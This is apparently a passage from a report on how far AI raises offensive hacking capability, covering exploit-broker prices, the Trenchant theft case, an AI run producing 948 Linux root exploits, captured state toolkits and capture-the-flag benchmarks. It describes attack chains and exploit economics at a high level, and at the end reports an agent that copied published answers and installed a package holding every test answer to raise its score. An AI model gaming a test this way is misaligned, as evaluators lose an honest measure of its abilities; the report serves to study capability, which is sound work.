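Researchers who find flaws often have no contacts in government, so many sell through an exploit broker, a company that buys exploits and resells them, mostly to governments. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) collects about 150 prices from leaks, court cases, contracts and news reports. AI research agents helped to compile it, and it misdates at least one prison sentence by four months, but few public sources cover so much of the market. It reports brokers' commissions of about 15% to 17%. In 2012, for example, a broker known as the Grugq took 15% of the $250,000 that a US government contractor paid for an iPhone exploit.

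The best record of sale terms comes from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team, whose emails leaked in 2015. In 2013 it agreed to pay $45,000 for an exploit for Flash, a browser add-on, with half up front and the rest in two monthly instalments. The researcher Max Smeets told Tech Monitor that buyers could cancel such instalments if someone discovered the exploit in use elsewhere, so the seller shares the risk of rediscovery. If the Flash exploit had a 10% chance of discovery each month, the seller would receive about $41,700 of the $45,000 on average.

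That sale was non-exclusive, so the seller could sell the same exploit again. Buyers pay more for exclusive rights because each additional user gives defenders another chance to notice the exploit. In 2024 a seller on a criminal forum offered an exploit for Fortinet's remote-access software for about $30,000, or about $60,000 for exclusive rights to the same code.

### Advertised prices

Some brokers publish the maximum they will pay for an exploit. The table lists their top offers for a complete attack on an iPhone, taken from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*.

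| Date | Broker | Top offer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 (briefly $1 million) |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million |

Operation Zero is a Russian company that sells only to Russian buyers. According to the compilation, the company cut its offer to $2.5 million in August 2025. But the TechCrunch article cited for this is about a new company, Advanced Security Solutions, which offered $20 million for tools that could hack any smartphone, so the cut is doubtful.

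Dellago, Simpson and Woods (2022), cited in the compilation, estimated that advertised prices rose about 44% a year, enough to double roughly every two years. Zerodium's iPhone offer rose faster, about 55% a year between 2015 and 2019. Crowdfense's rose only about 18% a year between 2019 and 2024.

Software makers also pay for flaws, but usually less than brokers do. Apple's bounty programme offers $2 million for some attacks on its devices. According to an undated page, Google offers $10,500 or $21,000 for an exploit against the version of Linux it uses in its cloud. Brokers pay more partly to keep the seller silent. A researcher who reports a flaw to the maker can take public credit for it and avoids the legal and moral risks of selling to a spy agency.

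Brokers also don't have to pay the prices they advertise. Advertising $20 million costs a broker almost nothing and attracts sellers and journalists, and the broker can still reject an exploit or haggle over its price. According to the compilation, Dellago and colleagues found that brokers typically paid 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum. Hacking Team bought a Windows exploit for $95,000 after the seller asked for $150,000.

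### What goes into a price

A seller has to recover the cost of failed projects as well as successful ones:

**lowest price worth accepting = cost of one project ÷ chance that it succeeds**

Suppose a project takes $100,000 worth of a skilled person's time, and one in four such projects produces a working exploit. The seller needs $400,000 for each exploit to break even. If AI cuts the cost of a project to $20,000 and raises the success rate to one in two, the seller needs $40,000. Whether buyers get that saving depends on how many other sellers have the same AI.

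An exploit's price depends partly on how hard the hacking is, but also on how long buyers expect the exploit to last and how badly they want the target. The table separates the parts of a price that reflect difficulty from those that don't.

| Part of the price | What raises it | Does it measure difficulty? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Long projects, many failures | Yes |
| Scarcity of skill | Few people who can do the work | Partly; it also rises when more buyers compete for them |
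| Reliability | Working on many versions without crashing | Yes, because it takes extra work |
| Exclusivity | A promise not to sell to anyone else | No |
| Expected life | A low chance of rediscovery or a patch | Indirectly; flaws that are hard to find tend to last |
| Demand | More buyers, richer buyers, popular targets | No |
| Legal risk | Sanctions, export rules, possible prison | No |

The non-technical parts of an exploit's price can be large. In 2007 the security researcher Charlie Miller published the offers that US government agencies had made him for the same Linux exploit. One agency offered $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

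An exploit's price also depends strongly on how long it is expected to keep working. Trend Micro, a security company, found that the price on criminal forums is likely to fall by half or more within months of a patch. The work that went into the exploit hasn't changed, although a rival can now study the patch to write another.

A low-priced exploit can also be very valuable to an attacker. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* argues that exploits for edge devices, such as the firewalls and remote-access systems between a company's network and the internet, are cheap for the access they give. Most state hacking doesn't depend on the most expensive exploits, either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* notes that mature intelligence agencies still mainly use known exploits, much as Joyce said in 2016 about the NSA's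 work.

### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Real prices for recent government hacking tools are rare. Some of the best figures come from the prosecution of Peter Williams, an Australian who ran Trenchant, the exploit-making unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris. According to Lawfare, Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency and then for one of the two companies that became Trenchant. The other was Azimuth Security, which the FBI paid $900,000 in 2016 to get into the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone.

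Between 2022 and 2025 Williams stole eight "cyber-exploit components" that Trenchant meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker, which Particle.news' *Ex-L3Harris Cyber Unit Chief Gets 87 Months for Selling Zero-Day Tools* identifies as Operation Zero. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes written contracts for an initial payment and periodic payments for support. Prosecutors said he sold the components for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, but he reportedly received $1.3 million.

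Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods. The Treasury sanctioned the broker the same day, as CyberScoop reported. Williams admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million.

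These figures give three very different average values for one component:

- **Received by Williams:** $1.3 million ÷ 8 = about $160,000
- **Maximum sale value:** $4 million ÷ 8 = $500,000
- **Loss to the company:** $35 million ÷ 8 = about $4.4 million

None of these figures measures the cost of developing a component. Williams had no development costs to recover and couldn't openly invite rival bids, so he had reason to accept a low price. The company's loss probably included years of sales to several governments, which depended on the components staying secret. The $35 million is therefore closer to what exclusive access was worth than to what the components cost to develop.

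The compilation compares the $160,000 average with Operation Zero's $20 million offer and concludes that the advertised price was 124 times the real one. That is unfair to the broker, because the $20 million was for a complete attack on a phone. A component may be only one part of such an attack, and the Justice Department has not named the products these eight components were for. The case is good evidence that a Russian broker could get tools made for Western governments for a few hundred thousand dollars each, but it shows little about how hard the tools were to build.

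### What 948 Linux exploits cost

A much better figure for production cost, at least for one kind of exploit, came out on 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a run in which an unreleased model produced exploits for 948 different flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each exploit lets an ordinary user take full control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

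*$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026) describes the stages in detail. Agents first chose 5,034 parts of the code to examine, covering 2.8 million lines, or about 7% of the kernel project. In 12 hours they found 2,308 possible flaws. Over 30 hours they reproduced 1,724 of these (75%) on virtual machines. They then wrote 1,169 working exploits for gaining privileges. After duplicates were removed, 948 distinct flaws remained. The agents also drafted patches, which people reviewed before sending them to the kernel's maintainers.

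The average cost was $1,279 per distinct flaw, including failed attempts. That is the break-even price in the formula above, minus the wages of the people who built the system and checked its work. The researchers also found and corrected an error in their testing. In an early run, 20 of 200 successful attacks had gained control through a different vulnerability from the one under test.

Other AI systems have found similar flaws. Bugcrowd reports that a system built by the security company Theori found one in about an hour from a single prompt, and that the resulting exploit worked on four major versions of Linux.

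The closest market prices are for exploits that do the same job. Zerodium offered $50,000 for one in 2015. Virus Bulletin's *Dark deals*, a study of criminal advertisements from 2023 and 2024, puts the average asking price at about $60,000. OpenAI put the notional value of all 948 exploits at $18.9 million to $66.3 million, based on past hacking-contest prizes that imply roughly $20,000 to $70,000 each. That total is 16 to 55 times the production cost.

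The total is much less meaningful than the cost per exploit. An agency that wants to gain privileges on Linux needs one reliable exploit and a few spares, so the 948th would be worth almost nothing to it. The maintainers were also fixing these flaws quickly, and a broker would pay little for an exploit likely to stop working within weeks. By the end of the ten-day study, 61 of the flaws had fixes in the kernel, partly because other developers had been working on the same problems independently.

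### Why a phone exploit is different

Comparing $1,279 with Crowdfense's $7 million would be an even bigger mistake. The agents found the Linux flaws themselves instead of starting from published ones, but someone using one of these exploits must already have limited access to the machine. An attack on a phone may have to get in through a message, break out of the messaging app's restricted environment, take over the operating system and survive a restart, all without the owner touching anything.

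Four such steps at $1,279 each would cost only about $5,000, but nobody has shown that the other steps are as cheap. Getting in from outside seems to be much harder, at least on Linux, where Mythos Preview produced no working remote exploit. Linux is also unusually convenient for automated testing, because its source code is public and it runs easily on thousands of virtual machines at once. Buyers of a phone exploit expect it to work on many models without crashing, and they expect support when the phone's maker changes something.

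AI's help with this last part is harder to price. STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) describes how a researcher built a Linux exploit for this year's TyphoonPwn contest. AI helped to find the flaw, trigger it and improve the exploit's timing, but the researcher found that it had clear blind spots and that human judgement was still crucial for the fine-tuning. OpenAI's newer model may need less human help, since its agents used at least ten exploitation techniques that were new to the outside experts OpenAI consulted.

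Bounties can mislead in the same way. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* lists how much it cost to have a model trigger individual software flaws, alongside the bounty for each one. Triggering one flaw with a $55,000 bounty cost $4.39. But the model only had to cause a crash or similar error, while a broker's customer would need to take control of the device.

### What a change in price would mean

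The clearest sign of uplift would be that the prices buyers actually pay for exploits of the same kind and quality fell while the number sold rose. If both fell, weaker demand would be the likelier explanation. But uplift might also cause weaker demand, because an agency with a good model could make its own exploits instead of buying them.

Prices could also fall because exploits don't last as long. Suppose an exploit is worth $1 million a year to an agency and should last two years, so the agency would pay up to about $2 million. If mass AI scanning cuts the expected life to six months, the most it would pay falls to $500,000, although the exploit is no easier to write. The agency would also need replacements more often, which could push prices back up.

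Political changes can also move prices. China's Tianfu Cup, a government-backed hacking contest, had a prize pool of $1.88 million in 2021 but only about $140,000 in 2023 and again in 2026. The contest now runs in secret under China's police ministry, which doesn't have to outbid foreign brokers for Chinese researchers' work. That explains the drop better than hacking becoming 13 times easier.

Rising exploit prices don't prove that AI isn't helping hackers. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that finding valuable flaws has not become a commodity, because top prices kept rising as automated tools improved and are now $7 million to $9 million. But Crowdfense was already offering those amounts in 2024, two years before AI models could write exploits on the current scale. The offers are also for the hardest targets, where better defences could raise prices even as AI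 makes attacks on everything else cheaper.

N-day exploits would be a better place to look for uplift among criminals. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* found that forum users typically offered about $2,000 for one. Turning Windows patches into exploits with Mythos Preview also cost Xiao and colleagues about $2,000 on average. At that cost, AI gives criminals a wider choice of exploits but doesn't save them much money. If forum prices for fresh N-day exploits fell to a few hundred dollars while the number on sale rose, that would be hard to explain without cheaper production.

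No public series of actual sale prices appears to cover 2026, so nobody outside the market can say whether AI has changed them. But the cost of producing exploits has fallen. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that a July run with the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 Linux exploits for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. The cost per exploit in October was 59% lower, even though maintainers had spent three months fixing flaws. Two runs with different models can't establish a steady trend, but a fall that large is better evidence of growing capability than anything in the brokers' price lists.

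Agencies could learn more from their own purchases. An agency that buys exploits knows what it paid, how many failed on delivery and whether unfamiliar sellers have started to offer good ones. Comparing those records for 2025 and 2026 would show whether AI had made exploits easier to get, at least from suppliers willing to deal with that government. The agency would still depend on its spies, or on an occasional prosecution like Williams's, to learn what a rival pays.

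## What private researchers have published about state hacking

Researchers outside government sometimes catch a state's hacking tools in use. They can then study the exploits, which show the difficulty of the work far better than prices do. Security companies also publish reports on whole campaigns, describing who the attackers hacked, how they did it and how long they kept access. These reports are the best public evidence of what skilled state hackers can do, but they cover only operations that somebody noticed and chose to write about.

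### From a captured sample to its maker

Getting a complete sample can be hard even when the victim is a security company. In early 2023 Kaspersky, a Russian firm, noticed that iPhones on its Moscow office Wi-Fi were contacting unfamiliar servers. Recovering the attack, now called Operation Triangulation, took several months. The phones' backups contained neither the exploit nor the malware, because the attackers deleted the message that delivered the exploit and ran their spyware only in memory. But the backups showed that a program Apple had abandoned years earlier had been sending data, which let the researchers recognise infected phones.

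The researchers then waited for the attackers to infect the phones again, this time with the traffic passing through a server the researchers controlled. They assumed the attackers were listening through the phones' microphones, so they met in person and sometimes put the phones in bags that block radio signals. The attackers had encrypted almost every stage separately, so the researchers had to alter each one on its way to the phone to read what followed. They caught the original attachment by damaging it in transit, so that the phone kept the decryption key but never ran the exploit that would have deleted the evidence. They recovered four zero-day exploits, the spyware and its add-on modules.

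Analysts work backwards from a sample's machine code to find which flaw each part uses and what the attacker gains from it. They can often date the code too. Each copy of Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, contained a record of the computers it had infected on the way. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* used 3,280 copies to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. In one case the attackers had compiled the worm 12 hours before the first infection.

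Researchers usually work out who made a hacking tool from its makers' mistakes. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues traced an exploit from a Saudi activist's iPhone to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments (*FORCEDENTRY*, 2021). The spyware deleted its entry from one table of the phone's records but left matching entries in another, a bug the researchers had seen only in NSO's product. It also used a process name from a 2020 attack on a journalist. The researchers had never published that name, so an imitator could hardly have copied it.

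Such evidence links tools to one another better than it links them to people. Chien, OMurchu and Falliere concluded in *W32.Duqu* that a spying tool nearly identical to Stuxnet came either from Stuxnet's authors or from someone who had its source code. Two tools that exploit the same flaws may not even share an author, as Kaspersky's Boris Larin told The Hacker News for *Coruna iOS Kit Reuses 2023 Triangulation Exploit Code in Recent Mass Attacks* (2026): "shared vulnerabilities alone don't prove shared authorship".

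Researchers usually need a leak or an insider to name the government behind a hacking team. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes the tools of a team that the company considered the most advanced it had seen. The programmers had left code names and a username in the files, and had written one encryption algorithm in an unusual way. Woodward (2015) pointed out in *Malware infecting hard disk firmware remained hidden for 15 years* that Kaspersky never mentioned the NSA, but that news reports blamed the agency. The reports had good reason to, because one of the code names also appeared in NSA documents that Der Spiegel had published. In 2016 Kaspersky found the same encryption quirk in the tools that the Shadow Brokers released.

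Researchers can't recover everything. The Equation Group encrypted part of its best spyware with a key calculated from the victim's computer, so a copy of the file is useless without that machine. Kaspersky blocked one of the group's attacks on the Firefox browser but never obtained the exploit. Nobody has publicly identified the flaw behind KISMET, an earlier NSO exploit. Even a complete sample contains only the developers' finished work, with no record of failed approaches or the people who worked on them.

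### Five captured toolkits

Stuxnet, which a Belarusian company reported in June 2010, is famous for using four zero-days, but at least two of them had already appeared elsewhere. According to Symantec's timeline, other malware was using one in November 2008, and a security magazine published details of another in April 2009, more than a year before Microsoft fixed it.

Stuxnet's creators knew their target unusually well. The malware reprogrammed industrial controllers and hid the changes from the plant's operators. Symantec reasoned that the attackers must have had the plant's design documents and built a copy of its equipment for testing. It guessed that the work took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers.

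Symantec called this scenario speculation, and a later discovery suggests that the whole project was much larger. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues analysed an older version that tried to damage the centrifuges by closing valves. Its developers were working on it by November 2005, more than three years before the earliest version Symantec had initially described. An estimate based on one version of a tool can miss most of the work that led to it.

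Kaspersky published its account of the Equation Group in February 2015. The group had a tool that could rewrite a hard drive's firmware, the built-in software that runs the drive, so that its spyware survived even if the victim erased the disk and reinstalled Windows. The later of the tool's two versions worked on 12 categories of drive from most of the big makers. Kaspersky found only a few victims of the tool and thought it was beyond the abilities of almost every other group in the world.

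The same group also captured an exploit from the hackers behind the 2009 Aurora attacks and used it against government users in Afghanistan. In 2008, it used two exploits that later appeared in Stuxnet, which led Kaspersky to conclude that the group and Stuxnet's developers were the same or worked closely together.

NSO's FORCEDENTRY exploit showed that comparable skill was for sale by 2021. The attacker needed only a victim's phone number or Apple username, and the victim did not have to do anything. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, found that the exploit abused an old format for compressing scanned documents. The format has no programming language, so NSO built a small computer out of more than 70,000 image-drawing commands and used it to run the next stage of the attack. Beer and Groß thought that NSO's abilities rivalled those previously associated with a handful of states.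 Any government that NSO accepted as a customer could therefore use top-tier exploits without employing anyone able to write them, which makes it hard to assign such governments to an attacker tier.

Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), researchers at Kaspersky, considered Operation Triangulation the most sophisticated chain of exploits they had ever seen. One exploit had about 11,000 lines of code. They were most puzzled by how the attackers got past a hardware protection in recent iPhones. The attackers used a feature of Apple's chips that none of Apple's software seemed to use and no public document described. The researchers guessed that Apple or the factory had built it for testing, but could not explain how the attackers had learned of it. The attackers may have experimented, stolen documents or had help from an insider. Someone assessing how much AI could help with such an attack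 would need to know which, because AI might speed up experiments but could not provide an insider.

### Coruna

On 3 March 2026, Google published a report on Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit with five complete attack chains and 23 exploits. The last group to use the kit had carelessly put a debugging copy online, which exposed the developers' internal names and comments, written in native English.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) gives outsiders their best view so far of how a professional team maintains its exploits. It lists the versions of Apple's iOS that each exploit works on. The five exploits that break into the browser cover every version released from September 2019 to December 2023, or about one exploit for every ten months of releases. It is less clear whether the team always had the next exploit ready, because it could have written some of them after Apple fixed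 the flaws, to use on phones that people hadn't updated.

Google has matched 12 of the 23 exploits to public CVE entries and may match more as its analysis continues. Anyone who counts a state's exploits from public vulnerability records could therefore miss nearly half of a kit like this.

Kaspersky's *Coruna* found that one of the kit's exploits was an updated version of one from Operation Triangulation. In 2023 Apple fixed the flaws this exploit used, but its code checked for an iOS version and processors released later that year. Kaspersky found that all five of the kit's exploits against the core of the operating system came from the same source code, so when the developers added support for newer phones, the old exploit gained it too. Kaspersky (2026) was confident that the same author had written these exploits for both operations.

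The kit's maker is probably American, though the public evidence comes partly from anonymous sources. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes Rocky Cole of the security company iVerify, who said the kit cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled tools that others had attributed to the US government. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence with surveillance tools* reports that two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that the company's Trenchant division had built at least part of it. Peter Williams ran Trenchant while selling its tools to a Russian broker. Google said it was unclear how the kit had spread, though Williams is an obvious suspect for the leak.

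Google first saw parts of the Coruna kit in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it. That summer a suspected Russian spying group used it on visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year Chinese criminals had put it on fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency. They added their own spyware, which contained comments that Google thought an AI model might have written. Like EternalBlue, Coruna gave criminals tools they could not have built. It may not be an isolated case, since Malpedia's *Coruna* (2026) lists a Google report from the same month on DarkSword, another iPhone exploit chain that several groups had adopted.

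### How long the tools stayed hidden

The table compares the earliest known use of each tool, or of the group behind it, with the date it became public.

| Case | Earliest known use | Became public | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, main version | June 2009 | June 2010 | 1 year |
| Stuxnet 0.5 | November 2007 | February 2013 | 5 years |
| Equation Group | 2001 | February 2015 | 14 years |
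| FORCEDENTRY | February 2021 | September 2021 | 7 months |
| Operation Triangulation | 2019 | June 2023 | 4 years |
| Coruna | February 2025 | March 2026 | 1 year |

The delays for the Equation Group and Operation Triangulation may look longer than they were for any single tool. The 14 years are for the Equation Group as a whole. Its hard-drive tool has a compilation date of June 2010, and if that date is genuine, the delay for that tool was less than five years. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware, dates the group behind Operation Triangulation to at least 2019, but the exploits that Kaspersky captured also worked on phones from 2022, so parts of them must have been newer. The delay for Coruna may look shorter than it was, because Kaspersky's dating of the code suggests that the kit existed by about December 2023, more than a year before Google saw it.

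These delays are all minimums, because attackers may have used a tool long before the first known trace. The sample also excludes every tool that is still secret. RAND could correct for this in its study of exploit lifetimes because it knew which exploits were still secret. Nobody outside the agencies has such a list for state operations, so there is no good way to calculate an average delay. Still, the cases show that public evidence of the best state work is often years old when it appears. FORCEDENTRY was exposed fastest, perhaps because NSO's customers used it on activists, whose phones the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto was already checking.

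### Reports on whole campaigns

A captured exploit shows what attackers could do at one step, and campaign reports add what happened before and after it. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) established the genre. It traced break-ins at 141 organisations to Unit 61398, a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. Many of the victims had called in Mandiant, so it could follow the intruders from the first deceptive email to the theft of documents. The intruders kept access to a victim's network for 356 days on average, and in one case for 1,764.

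Mandiant was the first to publish the evidence, but American intelligence officials told the New York Times at the time that they had been monitoring the unit for years. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five of the unit's officers. The unit succeeded mostly because employees opened attachments and companies did not look for intruders. It did not need remarkable exploits, which supports what Rob Joyce later said about persistence.

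It is less clear who first discovered Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into American infrastructure, including communications networks on Guam. Microsoft and the Five Eyes agencies published findings on the group on the same day, 24 May 2023. Microsoft told the New York Times that its analysts had found the group while investigating an intrusion at a US port. The group used little malware. It logged in with stolen passwords, used administration tools already on the machines, and disguised its traffic by sending it through hacked home and office routers. An operation like this leaves forensic analysts few malware samples to study.

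Microsoft thought that the group had been active since mid-2021. In February 2024 American agencies reported that it had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years, more than two years longer than Microsoft's date implied. The agencies were also surer about the group's purpose. Microsoft had moderate confidence that it wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis, while the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure more widely. The agencies didn't publish all their evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much of their assessment came from intercepted communications and how much from examining more victims.

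Companies keep much of their evidence private too. Langner (2011), a specialist in industrial control systems, noted that Symantec had confirmed many of his findings about Stuxnet's attack code. He found Symantec's account of how the worm first spread plausible, but he couldn't check it because he didn't have the data. Most campaign reports are similarly hard to check, because they depend on what a company saw on its customers' networks, and a rival with different customers may see a different part of the same campaign.

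### What the companies leave out

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay tried to measure the bias this creates in *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2020). They collected 629 commercial threat reports from 2009 to 2019. Of these, 82 (13%) discussed a targeted threat to civil society, such as activists, journalists or dissidents, and only 22 (about 3%) made it their main subject. They argue that companies concentrate on expensive threats to organisations that can afford their products, and that the published reports serve partly as advertising.

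Deibert is an expert, but he has a stake in the answer because he runs the Citizen Lab, which studies the attacks he says companies neglect. The 13% figure alone doesn't prove a bias, because nobody knows what share of real operations target civil society. If that share is also 13%, companies are reporting these operations in proportion. The explanation is still convincing, since a small charity rarely pays a security company to watch its network. The bias would probably make estimates of AI uplift overstate how much states rely on advanced techniques, because states can probably use simpler methods on victims with weak defences, and companies report those cases least.

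A second bias arises because careless attackers get caught more often. Suppose a careful team and a careless one each run 100 operations, and researchers discover 10 of the careful team's and 60 of the careless team's. The public record will then contain 70 operations, 60 of them by the careless team. An assessor who took that record as typical would overestimate how often state hackers make mistakes.

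The discoveries often involve luck. Kaspersky found the Equation Group through one computer in the Middle East that at least five other hacking groups had infected. Its researchers were studying one of the other infections when they noticed code that belonged to none of those groups. The company counted more than 500 victims but thought there had probably been tens of thousands. It had found only four major versions of one of the group's tools, although the latest was numbered 13, and concluded that it was probably seeing a small part of the group's activity.

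Companies may also be reluctant to expose their own government. Kaspersky uncovered two of the five cases, the Equation Group and Operation Triangulation, and some published evidence now links both to American intelligence or its contractors. Russian authorities used Operation Triangulation politically. The Stack's *Kaspersky dishes dirt on Operation Triangulation attacks* reports that Kaspersky gave the details to Russia's security service, the FSB, which hinted that agencies in NATO countries were responsible. Google did not name the surveillance company whose customer first used Coruna.

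The location of a company's customers also affects whose hacking it finds, so loyalty or fear isn't the only explanation. Kaspersky's customers included people in Russia and the Middle East, where American agencies had most reason to spy, which gave it a better chance of catching them. Symantec, an American company, described in great detail how Stuxnet worked, although it did not name a culprit. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had built the worm. An assessor can reduce the problem by reading reports from companies in several countries, but those reports will still miss operations against targets that no security company watches.

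### What an assessor can build

The public record is detailed enough to design realistic tests of the technical steps. Triangulation and Coruna both show that a full attack on an iPhone requires getting code running, taking over the core of the operating system, defeating the hardware protections, installing spyware and removing the traces. An assessor could give a model an old phone and test it on each step separately, then on the whole chain. Kaspersky notes that other researchers wrote their own exploits for two of Triangulation's flaws without seeing the attackers' code, so an assessor could compare the model's results with theirs. The published details are probably in the models' training data by now, so a failure would be more informative than a pass.

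The cases also support rough time estimates. SecurityWeek (2021) put the gap between BlastDoor, the Apple defence meant to stop such attacks, and FORCEDENTRY at eight months. NSO seems to have taken only about five, since BlastDoor arrived with iOS 14 in September 2020 and Marczak and colleagues believe the exploit was in use by February 2021. NSO may have had longer if it started on Apple's early test versions or already knew the flaw. These estimates are in calendar time and don't show how many people worked on the exploit.

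Staffing estimates are usually much cruder. Mandiant judged from the size of Unit 61398's headquarters that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people worked there. Numbers left in the tools sometimes help researchers estimate the scale of operations. Kaspersky found what looked like infection counters in three Equation Group files from 2008. The counters rise by 4,488 in 78 days, or about 1,700 a month, though Kaspersky's own estimate was 2,000 a month. Even if that estimate is right, it doesn't show how many operators the work took or how many infections gave them anything useful.

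Failed operations are the biggest gap in public reports, because without them nobody can calculate a success rate. Suppose the reports describe 20 successful intrusions by a group but don't show how many it attempted. If it made 25 attempts, it succeeded 80% of the time, and AI could raise that rate by at most a quarter. If it made 400, it succeeded 5% of the time, and AI could in principle raise the rate twentyfold.

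## Contests, bug bounties and the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge as measures of AI hacking

Unlike most reports on real intrusions, a test records failures as well as successes, so its results can be used to calculate a success rate. That rate applies only to the tasks tested, so its usefulness depends on how closely they resemble real attacks. Four kinds of open test are, in rough order of increasing realism, capture-the-flag contests, bug bounties, the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US military's research agency DARPA, and simulated networks called cyber ranges. The order is rough because bug bounties involve real targets, which cyber ranges only imitate.

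### Turning skill into a number

The simplest score is the share of tasks solved. It depends on how hard the tasks are and how many attempts the model gets, so a score of 60% means little by itself. Many testers therefore measure difficulty by timing people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)**

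Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and b sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A tester who requires 80% reliability would therefore give the same model a horizon of 15 minutes.

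The result also depends on whose time testers use for t. Some use the time of the first team to solve a task in a contest, and others use the median player's time, which may be far longer. UK AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

### Capture the flag

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) contests. Each task comes with a description, some files and often a server to attack. A program checks whether the model submitted the correct hidden string, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work. The first human team to solve the easiest task took two minutes, and the first to solve the hardest took almost 25 hours. In 2024 the best models, without hints, solved no task that had taken the first human team longer than 11 minutes.

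Two years later, the test had little room left to measure improvement. Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the tasks on a single attempt and 97% when allowed ten attempts.

UK AISI's own tasks remained a useful measure only a little longer. UK AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview solved 73% of them a year later. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the time horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well above that trend, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A model with a perfect score on six tasks could still have a true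 success rate of only about 55% on similar ones. The institute had to limit how much text the models could process, because without the limit they succeed too often for their time horizon to be measured.

Contests against people give a more intuitive comparison, but a rank can mislead. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two contests held in March 2025. In the first, four of seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The best agent came 20th, which put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams but only the top 13% of those that solved anything. All the challenges were in cryptography and reverse engineering, and the agents could do them without contacting another machine. In the second, broader contest, the best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th. About two-thirds of these challenges required working with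 external machines. One agent that had solved 19 challenges in the first contest solved only five in the second because its designers had not equipped it to do this.

By 2026 AI agents were winning hacking contests. Shapira reports that the security firm Veria Labs took first place among 688 teams at the BSidesSF contest with a system that ran several models in parallel and solved all 52 challenges. Fifteen other teams also got the maximum score, so the contest was too easy to show how far ahead the system was, if at all. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested agents on fresh challenges from another contest and reports that the best one would have placed second among the top ten human teams, for $96 in model fees. Some challenges that people found hard were easy for agents, and vice versa. A task that takes a person ten hours may take a model ten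 minutes, so human completion time is a weaker measure of how hard a task is for AI.

The human baseline is also changing. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 contest had registered AI agents. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, compared with 26 hours two years earlier, although the challenges and the players had changed too. If people use AI to finish a four-hour task in two hours, a tester who times them will credit a model that solves the same task with only a two-hour task. Some organisers are keeping AI out. EPFL, a Swiss university, says that its LakeCTF is the first major open contest to ban AI completely, which could make it a useful source of solve times for people working without AI.

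### Answers on the internet

Organisers and players often publish solutions after a contest, so a model may have seen them in training or may look them up. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared scores on an old public set of CTF tasks with scores in five live contests, whose solutions did not yet exist. Three models averaged 14.4% on the old set and 6.3% in the live contests. The live challenges may have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure memorisation directly.

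The logs are better evidence. When the researchers gave an agent web search, its score on the old set rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. In the logs, they found 71 attempts to use published answers, and in 63 of them the agent copied the hidden string itself. In one case it installed a software package that contained every answer in the test.

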